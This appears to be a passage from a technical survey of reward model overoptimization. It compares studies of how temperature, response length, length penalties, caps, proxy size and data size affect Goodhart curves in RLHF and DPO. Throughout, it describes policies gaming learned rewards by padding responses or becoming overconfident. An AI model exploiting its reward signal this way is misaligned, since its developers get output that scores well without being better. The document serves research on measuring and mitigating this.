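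Under this rule, more confident policies need higher temperatures, as in Du and colleagues' experiments with majority voting. For example, a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.3 at temperature 0.6. A policy with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 needs a temperature of about 1.27 to reach the same entropy.

Neither study can show how rollout temperature affects overoptimization, because each uses nearly the same standard of correctness for training and evaluation. A wrong program could pass an incomplete set of tests, but neither comparison measures how often this happened. If the proxy were exploitable, wider exploration could find more exploits as well as more good answers, as it does in best-of-n.

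### Rollout temperature with an exploitable proxy

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, used a proxy that is easy to exploit, namely the policy's own certainty. One of their four rewards is the average log-probability per token,

r(x, y) = (1/L) · log π(y | x)

where L is the response's length. The other three also measure how concentrated the next-token distributions are. A policy can raise all four without solving more problems, simply by becoming more predictable. And since the current policy supplies the probabilities, the proxy changes during training, unlike a fixed reward model.

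The team used 6,753 programming problems to train the same 1.5B model that *Scaling Up RL* started from. The gold reward was accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems with tests. When the team trained on the proxy, this accuracy rose and then fell at every rollout temperature. When they trained on real test results instead, it reached 15.4% and did not collapse.

| proxy reward | peak at 0.8 (%) | peak at 1.2 (%) | end at 0.8 (%) | end at 1.2 (%) |
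|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-certainty | 15.1 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| token entropy | 15.9 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| trajectory entropy | 15.2 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| probability disparity | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Temperature had no consistent effect on the height of the peak. The runs at temperature 1.2 ended lower for all four rewards, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Each accuracy comes from four answers to each of 279 problems, so its sampling error could be as large as 1.1 points. The consistent direction is therefore better evidence than any single difference. But the runs may have differed in length, and a longer run has more time to collapse.

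The default runs at temperature 1 are harder to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of them that are difficult to reconcile. According to the main text, all four certainty rewards shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100. According to the appendix, responses grew almost to the cap of 8,192 tokens under three of the four. The comparison between temperatures 0.8 and 1.2 is therefore safer.

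Jin and colleagues recommend using certainty rewards only early in training, with a high temperature. If training stops at the peak, the lower final accuracy at 1.2 doesn't matter, but the peaks in the table give little reason to prefer 1.2. The lower final accuracy may partly reflect an interaction between the training and test temperatures, since the team tests finished policies at 0.6 by default. If training makes two policies equally certain at their own rollout temperatures, the one trained at 1.2 will be more certain at 0.6.

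### Deployment temperature

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, sampled from trained 3B-parameter policies at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. UltraRM, a 13B reward model, supplied the gold reward. They compared four training methods. Two used a learned proxy reward to label responses, so the policy could exploit the proxy's errors. The other two were ordinary DPO and an iterative version that collected new preference labels during training.

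Gold reward was highest at a temperature of 0.7 for every method and considerably lower at other temperatures, except that a policy from one of the proxy-based methods did about as well at 1.0. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO), the simpler of the two proxy-based methods, had a smaller advantage over DPO at lower temperatures.

Testing at temperature 1 may therefore give a lower gold reward than the same weights can achieve at 0.7. If this drop is the same at every checkpoint, the whole curve shifts down and its peak stays at the same training step. If the drop grows during training, the peak also comes earlier. These results can't distinguish the two cases, because they cover only selected finished policies. The team chose the DPO checkpoint by its gold reward, so that policy was near its peak. A policy far past its peak might respond differently to temperature, since a low temperature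 could concentrate its samples on whatever exploit it had learned.

It is also unclear whether optimization changed the best temperature, because the starting policy might have done best at 0.7 too. Sampling the starting policy and several checkpoints at each temperature would settle this without further training.

### Why length is an easy exploit

The better response in a training pair is often the more detailed one, so a reward model can predict many preferences correctly by favouring length. This stops working when the policy writes responses longer than any in the training pairs, which is Gao and colleagues' example of extremal Goodhart.

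Suppose gold reward depends only on length and equals 0.4ℓ − 0.04ℓ² for a response of ℓ hundred tokens. Extra detail helps at first, but padding eventually makes the response worse. The training pairs contain only responses of 100 to 300 tokens, where longer is always better, and the reward model learns a straight line through the gold rewards at the two ends of that range.

| response length (tokens) | gold reward | proxy reward |
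|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 800 | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 2.52 |

The proxy is almost perfect within the range of the training data. But as the policy's responses keep getting longer, the gold reward peaks at 500 tokens and falls back to its starting level by 1,000.

Responses can also get longer with very little increase in KL. Suppose a policy ends its response with the same small probability after every token. If training changes only this probability and multiplies the average length by r, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about r − 1 − log r nats. That is 0.31 nats for doubling the length and 1.6 for quadrupling it. By comparison, choosing the best of four responses gives a KL of 0.64 nats. Real policies don't end their responses at random, so their KL will differ, but a KL penalty that strongly limits other changes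 may still allow responses to grow a lot.

In Xiong and colleagues' iterated DPO runs, the average response grew from 161 tokens after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third. The researchers suspect that the longer responses account for part of the rise in gold reward. Length can't account for all the differences between their methods, because the repeated version of RSO reached a higher gold reward than the single-step version (2.59 versus 2.25) with shorter responses (240 tokens versus 275).

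The gold measure may also favour longer responses. In a larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained a 7B policy on preferences from UltraRM and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The policy won 30.5% of the comparisons, but only 24.2% after a statistical correction for length. The researchers think UltraRM, the gold model in their smaller experiments, may be biased towards longer responses. Such a bias delays the measured peak. In the invented example, a bonus of 0.1 for every 100 tokens would move the apparent gold peak from 500 tokens to 625.

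### Length in direct alignment

Methods such as DPO can overoptimize even without a separate reward model, because the policy defines an *implicit reward*, a coefficient times log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia policies with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting policy for each size. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

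For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B policy moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues instead found that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance. But in direct alignment the policy also defines the implicit reward, so changing the policy's size changes the proxy too.

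The researchers then added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8B policy. This moved the *frontier*, the best win rate available at each KL distance, but the win rate still rose and then fell, so length was not the only thing the policies could exploit. At small KL distances, the corrected policy did worse than the standard one. The researchers think the correction may even have made overoptimization worse.

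The researchers measured how much the policies relied on length by fitting a straight line relating each response's log probability ratio, log(π/π₀), to its length. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a policy relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is limited. The effect of the budget could also arise because extra tokens add little KL, and a tightly constrained policy would be expected to start with the changes that add the least.

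Some of the correlation arises because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer responses. If tokens contribute independently, this effect should strengthen as the policy moves further from its starting point. It therefore doesn't explain why length mattered more under tight budgets, but it may explain part of the result for the 1B policy, which reached the largest KL distances.

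All these measurements used temperature 1 and a cap of 512 tokens. Overoptimization also occurred with a Gemma policy on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, but the length analysis covers only the Pythia policies and Reddit summaries.

### Correcting the reward for length

The most obvious correction is to subtract a penalty for every token. The policy can then earn reward just by writing less, even if the answers get worse. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that penalties of this kind lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. They propose multiplying the reward instead:

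corrected reward = R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of the rollouts for the same prompt. A response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short.

The team trained Qwen3 policies for 400 steps against a learned reward model, with and without this rescaling. They used a rollout temperature of 1 and tested the finished policies at temperature 0. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are benchmarks in which a judge model compares answers. Of the two, only the AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.

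| policy | Arena-Hard score | average tokens | AlpacaEval score | average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of the 8B policy's Arena-Hard answers, while rescaling kept their length almost unchanged and produced a slightly higher score. Writing longer answers was therefore an easy way to get high reward, but it wasn't necessary.

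Whether the 4B policy appears overoptimized depends on the gold measure. Standard training raised its Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 6, so Arena-Hard alone would show no overoptimization. The 8B policy improved on both, so the smaller policy may have relied more on length, as in the direct-alignment study. The team compares only finished policies, so the results don't show whether rescaling moved the peak in the gold score or delayed the decline after it.

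The rescaling was surprisingly weak in the chat runs, where α was 0.00133 and a response of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. It probably still worked because of how the team computed R. They subtracted the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the response, then used a sigmoid function to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Early in training, two responses scoring 0 and 1 above the reference get rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, so the length term hardly matters. Later, responses scoring 6 and 7 above it get 0.9975 and 0.9991. That gap of 0.0016 is about the size of the penalty for doubling the length, and GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. This explanation fits the training record, in which responses first grew longer and then shorter.

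A length penalty can have side effects that don't show up in measurements of response length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3B Llama policy with GRPO against the same reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four seeds at each setting. The penalty shortened responses, but the policies also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

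They call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that optimization pressure moves from the corrected bias to a related one. A simpler possible explanation is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a policy under pressure to be brief may drop them even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. It may also leave out intermediate steps that help with open-ended questions. Comparing the reward model's scores for confident and hedged answers of equal length would show whether it scores confidence higher. Whatever the mechanism, the gold reward fell while the targeted bias shrank. None of the 30 published correction studies the researchers surveyed reports enough evidence to rule out such an outcome.

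In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) change the reward model instead of adding a penalty. They train two outputs on the same internal features, one that tracks length and one that is as uncorrelated with length as possible, and discard the length output before RL. They also plot judge scores against response length for a range of hyperparameters, because a setting may appear better only because it produces longer answers. The same plot would be useful for comparing temperatures.

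### What a length cap does to the curve

A length cap limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's preference for long responses. In the invented example, a cap of 400 tokens would make the gold curve rise to 0.96 and level off before the peak, as if the reward model were safe to optimize. With a cap of 800 tokens, the curve would peak at 1.00, fall to 0.64 and then flatten. If the policy finds other exploits, the curve could start falling again after responses reach the cap.

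A cap on response length can also lower the peak by cutting off good responses. In one of Li, Lou and colleagues' mathematics experiments with correct-answer rewards, standard training of a 1.5B policy reached 41.0% on AIME 2024, with responses averaging 12,885 tokens. A method that cut off training responses at a fixed length reached 34.8% with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 32.5% with 4,000. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the limits made almost no difference to accuracy. The same cap may therefore lower the peak on hard prompts but not on easy ones.

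Results also depend on whether the trainer gives cut-off responses a negative reward or excludes them from the update. At the start of Liu and colleagues' AceReason training, about 30% of responses exceeded the cap of 8,000 tokens. Excluding cut-off responses helped at 8,000 tokens, made little difference at 24,000 and slightly lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks at 32,000. A negative reward turns the cap into a length penalty, so the incentive to write shorter responses can differ between runs with the same cap. A learned reward model may also give an unfinished response a high score.

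Jin and colleagues trained their 1.5B policy on certainty rewards, an exploitable proxy, with response-length caps of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and it collapsed under both. The runs with the higher cap ended in short, overconfident responses, so there was little for a cap to cut off. This result is weak evidence about reward models that favour length, where responses would grow towards the cap.

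*Scaling Up RL* also raised its cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens in the last of eight training runs, but the team halved the number of rollouts per prompt at the same time, and the rewards came from automatic checks. Li, Lou and colleagues' chat runs do have a learned reward model and growing responses, but all use a training cap of 4,096 tokens. With standard training, the finished policies averaged more than 2,300 tokens on Arena-Hard, so some of their rollouts may already have reached the cap. If so, a higher cap would have let the responses grow further, and the 4B policy's length-corrected score might have fallen by more than 6 points.

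## Which published trends recur under other settings

Several studies of overoptimization compare more than one starting policy, usually models of different sizes, but few vary the temperature or the length cap. These settings differ between studies, though, so comparing studies gives some idea of whether a trend depends on them. Researchers have most often followed up on five trends from Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper: gold reward rises and then falls, two simple formulas fit the curves, a KL penalty acts like early stopping, larger proxy reward models do better, and more preference data helps.

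*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the best-of-n formula from the 2022 experiment to grade 14 public reward models. The table lists these two studies and the others that bear most directly on the five trends.

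| study | starting policy | supervised fine-tuning | temperature | length cap (tokens) | optimizer | gold measure | runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series, 1.2B and 6B | 2 epochs on human demonstrations | not stated | 256 | best-of-n, PPO | 6B reward model | several seeds for some points |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | 3 epochs on 10,000 demonstrations | 1 | 256 | best-of-n, PPO | 7B reward model | 5 proxies; 3 PPO seeds in the main comparison |
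| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | yes | 1 | 512 | DPO, IPO, SLiC | GPT-4 win rate | 7 constraint strengths per size and method |
| Wolf and colleagues | Pythia 410M | same demonstrations as Coste | 1 | 256 | PPO in four rounds | 7B reward model | 8 seeds for nearly every method |
| Kim and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct | as released | 1 | 1,024 (PPO) | best-of-n, PPO | correct answers; a 7B reward model | 14 proxies |
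| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | as released | not stated | 2,048 (nominal) | online DPO | 32B judge | 1 per setting |
| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | as released | 1 | 1,024 | best-of-n, reweighting | 70B reward model | 10 data sizes per setting |

Every study in this table that states a temperature used 1, so no trend here is known to hold at any other temperature. Length caps range from 256 to about 2,000 tokens across studies, but no study varied its cap.

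Coste and colleagues trained with PPO on untruncated samples but used top-p sampling at 0.9 elsewhere. If truncation cut a tenth of the probability at every position, the truncated policy would be 27 nats from the untruncated one over a 256-token response, so their best-of-n and PPO curves may start from noticeably different policies. They also estimate PPO's KL distance as half the average squared log probability ratio, which is accurate only for small changes. If they applied this estimate to whole responses, a reported distance of 150 nats would correspond to a true distance of at most 17. Wolf and colleagues built on the same setup, so their distances of 200 nats may need the same correction.

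The experiments in the table differ in nearly every respect, so when a trend recurs in another row, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or data. But showing how the trend depends on any one setting requires an experiment that varies that setting and holds the rest fixed.

### Rise, peak and fall

The basic shape of the overoptimization curve recurs across more settings than any other trend. It has appeared with PPO, best-of-n and three direct alignment methods, on instructions, summaries and stories, and with reward models, GPT-4 and other judges as the gold measure. Gao and colleagues also mention visually similar results in a second environment, WebGPT, where a model answers questions by browsing the web.

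The fall in gold reward recurs less reliably than the initial rise. Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing the fall with best-of-n when the proxy's training labels were all correct. They went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. To make the fall visible, they used proxies trained with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, a rate meant to reflect how often human annotators disagree.

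Their average curve was hard to interpret because the curves for individual proxies differed. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed. With correct labels, the proxy with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. This result fits poorly with a hypothesis of Gao and colleagues, who had found weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. It also casts doubt on studies with one run per setting, since changing the seed alone can determine whether a curve falls.

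Some runs showed no clear decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies trained with answer-only judges were still near their highest gold rating at the last recorded rating. In the direct-alignment study, the 6.9B policy showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected response. In both cases, performance might have declined with longer training or a looser constraint.

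### How far the formulas carry over

The direct-alignment study is the main evidence that the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL, holds outside its original setting. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But the study also notes that a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula. A quadratic in d that starts at zero is the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), so these data support a curve with a single hump against √KL but don't show which of the two 2022 formulas is better.

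Kim and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to curves on MATH-500, with up to 1,024 samples per problem (5.9 nats). They then condensed each pair of fitted curves into one number, the *degree of overoptimization*:

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is √KL, f is the fitted gold curve, g is the fitted proxy curve, and both integrals run from 0 to the largest √KL reached. If proxy and gold rise together, γ is 0. Across reward models, γ was closely related to best-of-64 accuracy and to PPO results, where it explained more than 70% of the variation.

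Despite its name, γ measures the gap between the proxy and gold curves, not the fall in gold reward. If half the variance in a proxy's scores is independent Gaussian noise, gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward and never falls, yet γ is 1. If the proxy curve is g = x and the gold curve is f = x(1 − 0.25x), gold reward peaks at 4 nats and has begun to fall by 5.9, but γ is only 0.68. A reward model that never causes overoptimization in the strict sense can therefore have a worse γ than one that does. It makes sense that γ predicts trained performance, because noise in a proxy wastes optimization whether or not gold reward eventually falls.

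Results from the two starting policies in that study weakly suggest that the policy matters. The researchers tested 16 benchmark designs for predicting γ with little compute. With correct answers as the gold measure, 15 of the 16 predicted γ less well for Llama 3 8B Instruct than for MetaMath-Mistral. Llama's less predictable formatting could explain this, since the researchers found it hard to control and it matters for reward models that score each step.

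Gao and colleagues also drew a prediction from their formula that no one has tested fairly. Suppose training proceeds in k rounds with a fresh proxy each time, each round covers a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same. The gold rewards of the rounds then add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented values used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, four rounds would raise the predicted gold reward at d = 2.72 from 0.82 to 1.95. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the last policy, gold reward instead collapsed in the second round and stayed low. But each of their rounds ran for 6,000 steps and went well past its peak, while the prediction is for four short rounds of 0.46 nats each, which is so close to the start that the formula is unreliable.

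### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. At any given KL distance, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at each distance, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

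To test this elsewhere, an experimenter can plot gold score against KL for runs with different penalties. If the penalty only determines where a run stops, all the runs should lie on one curve. The direct-alignment study comes closest to passing this test, since a single curve fit its runs at seven constraint strengths well. However, IPO ended at lower KL than DPO with the same constraint coefficient, so the coefficient alone did not determine the final KL.

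Coste and colleagues varied the KL penalty for single proxies trained on noisy labels. A coefficient of 0.2 eliminated the fall in gold reward but significantly reduced final performance. This is consistent with the penalty acting as early stopping, if it halted the policy well before gold reward peaked. They also optimized against five proxies at once, using either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A KL coefficient of 0.01 then prevented the fall with no notable loss in performance. This second result isn't evidence against the early-stopping explanation, because combining the proxies changes the reward itself.

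*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes a regularization sweep that at first seems to show the opposite. The sweep varies DPO's coefficient β (unrelated to the β of the fitted formulas), which sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its reference. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 with an answer-only judge, training for about 260 steps. The weakest constraint (0.002) reached the highest gold rating, peaking at 1,122 Elo against 357 for the strongest (0.1). Under the Elo formula, that gap is a preference of about 82 to 1. Weaker constraints gave higher ratings throughout, except that 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

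In the direct-alignment study, by contrast, policies with a loose constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse. Both results could hold if every run in the online sweep stopped early, while still on the rising part of its curve. A weaker constraint would then have let the policy climb further in the same number of steps. The runs may have been that short, since the stored KL values at the peaks are only 0.061 for the strongest constraint and 0.887 for the weakest.

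The researchers smoothed those KL values before storing them, and some are negative, which a KL divergence can't be. We therefore can't use them to tell whether the runs share one gold curve or where that curve would peak. The sweep shows only that loosening the constraint helped over 260 steps in single runs with one judge.

### Larger proxies

The effect of proxy size is the best supported of the five trends, because several teams have varied proxy size while holding the policy fixed. Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of size. For reinforcement learning, they could fit the curves with the same α for every proxy and a β that shrank as the proxy grew. With α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the curve's peak from 0.82 to 1.01 and moves it from 7.4 nats to 16.4.

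Larger proxies also gave better final or peak gold reward in most later comparisons. Coste and colleagues compared proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues got consistently better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4B policy peaked at 1,488 Elo with a 4B answer-only judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge, so the gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. With thinking judges, the trend reversed between 8B and 14B, from 1,507 to 1,451, but that difference may be noise because each judge had only one run.

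None of the later studies checks how α and β change with proxy size, so the only evidence for the coefficient trends is the original experiment. Step counts also complicate comparisons between proxy sizes. Coste and colleagues trained policies for 6,000 steps against their largest proxy and 3,000 against the others, because policies moved more slowly from their starting point against the largest. If all runs had stopped at 3,000 steps, the largest proxy would have looked safer partly because its policy had moved less.

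### More preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no simple law relating α and β to the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The number of distinct comparisons mattered more than the number of training steps. Average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

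More data also helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments, for both best-of-n and PPO. Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the SFT checkpoint each round and trained that round's proxy on either all the comparisons so far or a sample of constant size. Using all the comparisons gave higher gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* contains a possible counterexample. Training a thinking judge on labelled pairs for 300 steps instead of 250 raised its accuracy on human-written stories from 79.2% to 82.3%, but using the 250-step judge as the reward produced a better policy. Only repeating the runs with other seeds could show whether this effect is real.

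Aouad and colleagues tried to find the missing law for data. They took 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding, from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. The policy generated 600 responses to each prompt. These were paired into 300 comparisons per prompt, and the gold model labeled all 300,000. The proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

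For the test, the same policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team computed the gold reward of best-of-n for n up to 8,192 (8 nats) and recorded the highest point on each curve. They fitted the peak heights for ten data sizes with a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This is the growth their theoretical limit predicts when data are the bottleneck.

With noiseless labels, the fit had an R² of 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy, 0.989 for the 1.7B and 0.972 for the 4B. For the 0.6B proxy, linear fits in √M and M reached only 0.803 and 0.571, respectively. When labels were sampled according to the gold model's confidence, a third of them differed from the noiseless ones and R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

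There is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but only weak evidence that it follows a square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M (R² = 0.998). For the 0.6B proxy, log M had an R² of 0.990 with noiseless labels and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when labels were noiseless. More data would make the two forms easier to distinguish, since a hundred times as many comparisons would add another 59% of the improvement seen so far under √(log M) and 74% under log M.

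Increasing M also increased the number of prompts and weight updates. The team added prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies made one pass over the data, using 600 comparisons per weight update, so the smallest dataset allowed only one update. Gao and colleagues' check with repeated passes suggests that extra updates alone don't explain the gains. It remains unclear whether 300,000 comparisons on 100 prompts would work as well as on 1,000, which is probably important for anyone paying for labels.

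If a well-trained proxy's gold curve was still rising at n = 8,192, its true peak is higher than the recorded one. The estimate at that n is also noisy, because each prompt has a pool of 8,192 responses and only the best one is selected, which leaves 128 responses across all prompts. If their gold rewards vary as much as those of ordinary responses, the standard error is about 0.09 standard deviations.

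### The settings that stayed fixed

Aouad and colleagues describe their law as robust across model sizes, noise and optimization procedures. The model sizes are those of the proxy. The optimization procedures are best-of-n and *tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses as ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would, without training a policy. Both use the same 8,192 responses, so neither can find an exploit that the starting policy didn't produce in that sample.

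The starting policy and its temperature never changed, so the claim of robustness doesn't extend to them. The theory gives a reason to expect that changing them would matter, because its limit on the gold gain is proportional to σ, the spread of gold reward within a prompt. If the experiments follow that limit, a policy with half the spread should show about half the slope in √(log M). The published fits can't test this, because a and b were free to take any value and the fits tested only whether the line was straight.

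The shape of the reward distribution may matter as well. The theory assumes Gaussian gold rewards, and the team checked this on four test prompts. All four distributions had negative skew (−0.22 to −0.75), so very good responses were probably rarer than under a Gaussian. The growth in √(log M) still held. A different temperature or more fine-tuning could change both the spread and the skew.

To test the effect of temperature alone, someone could sample the 128 test prompts again at a temperature of 0.7, score the new responses with the existing proxies and gold model, measure σ at both temperatures, and compare the slopes. Training new proxies on pairs sampled at 0.7 would show what happens when the proxy changes along with the policy, as it does whenever a developer repeats the whole procedure. The same two steps would work for an earlier SFT checkpoint or a shorter length cap.
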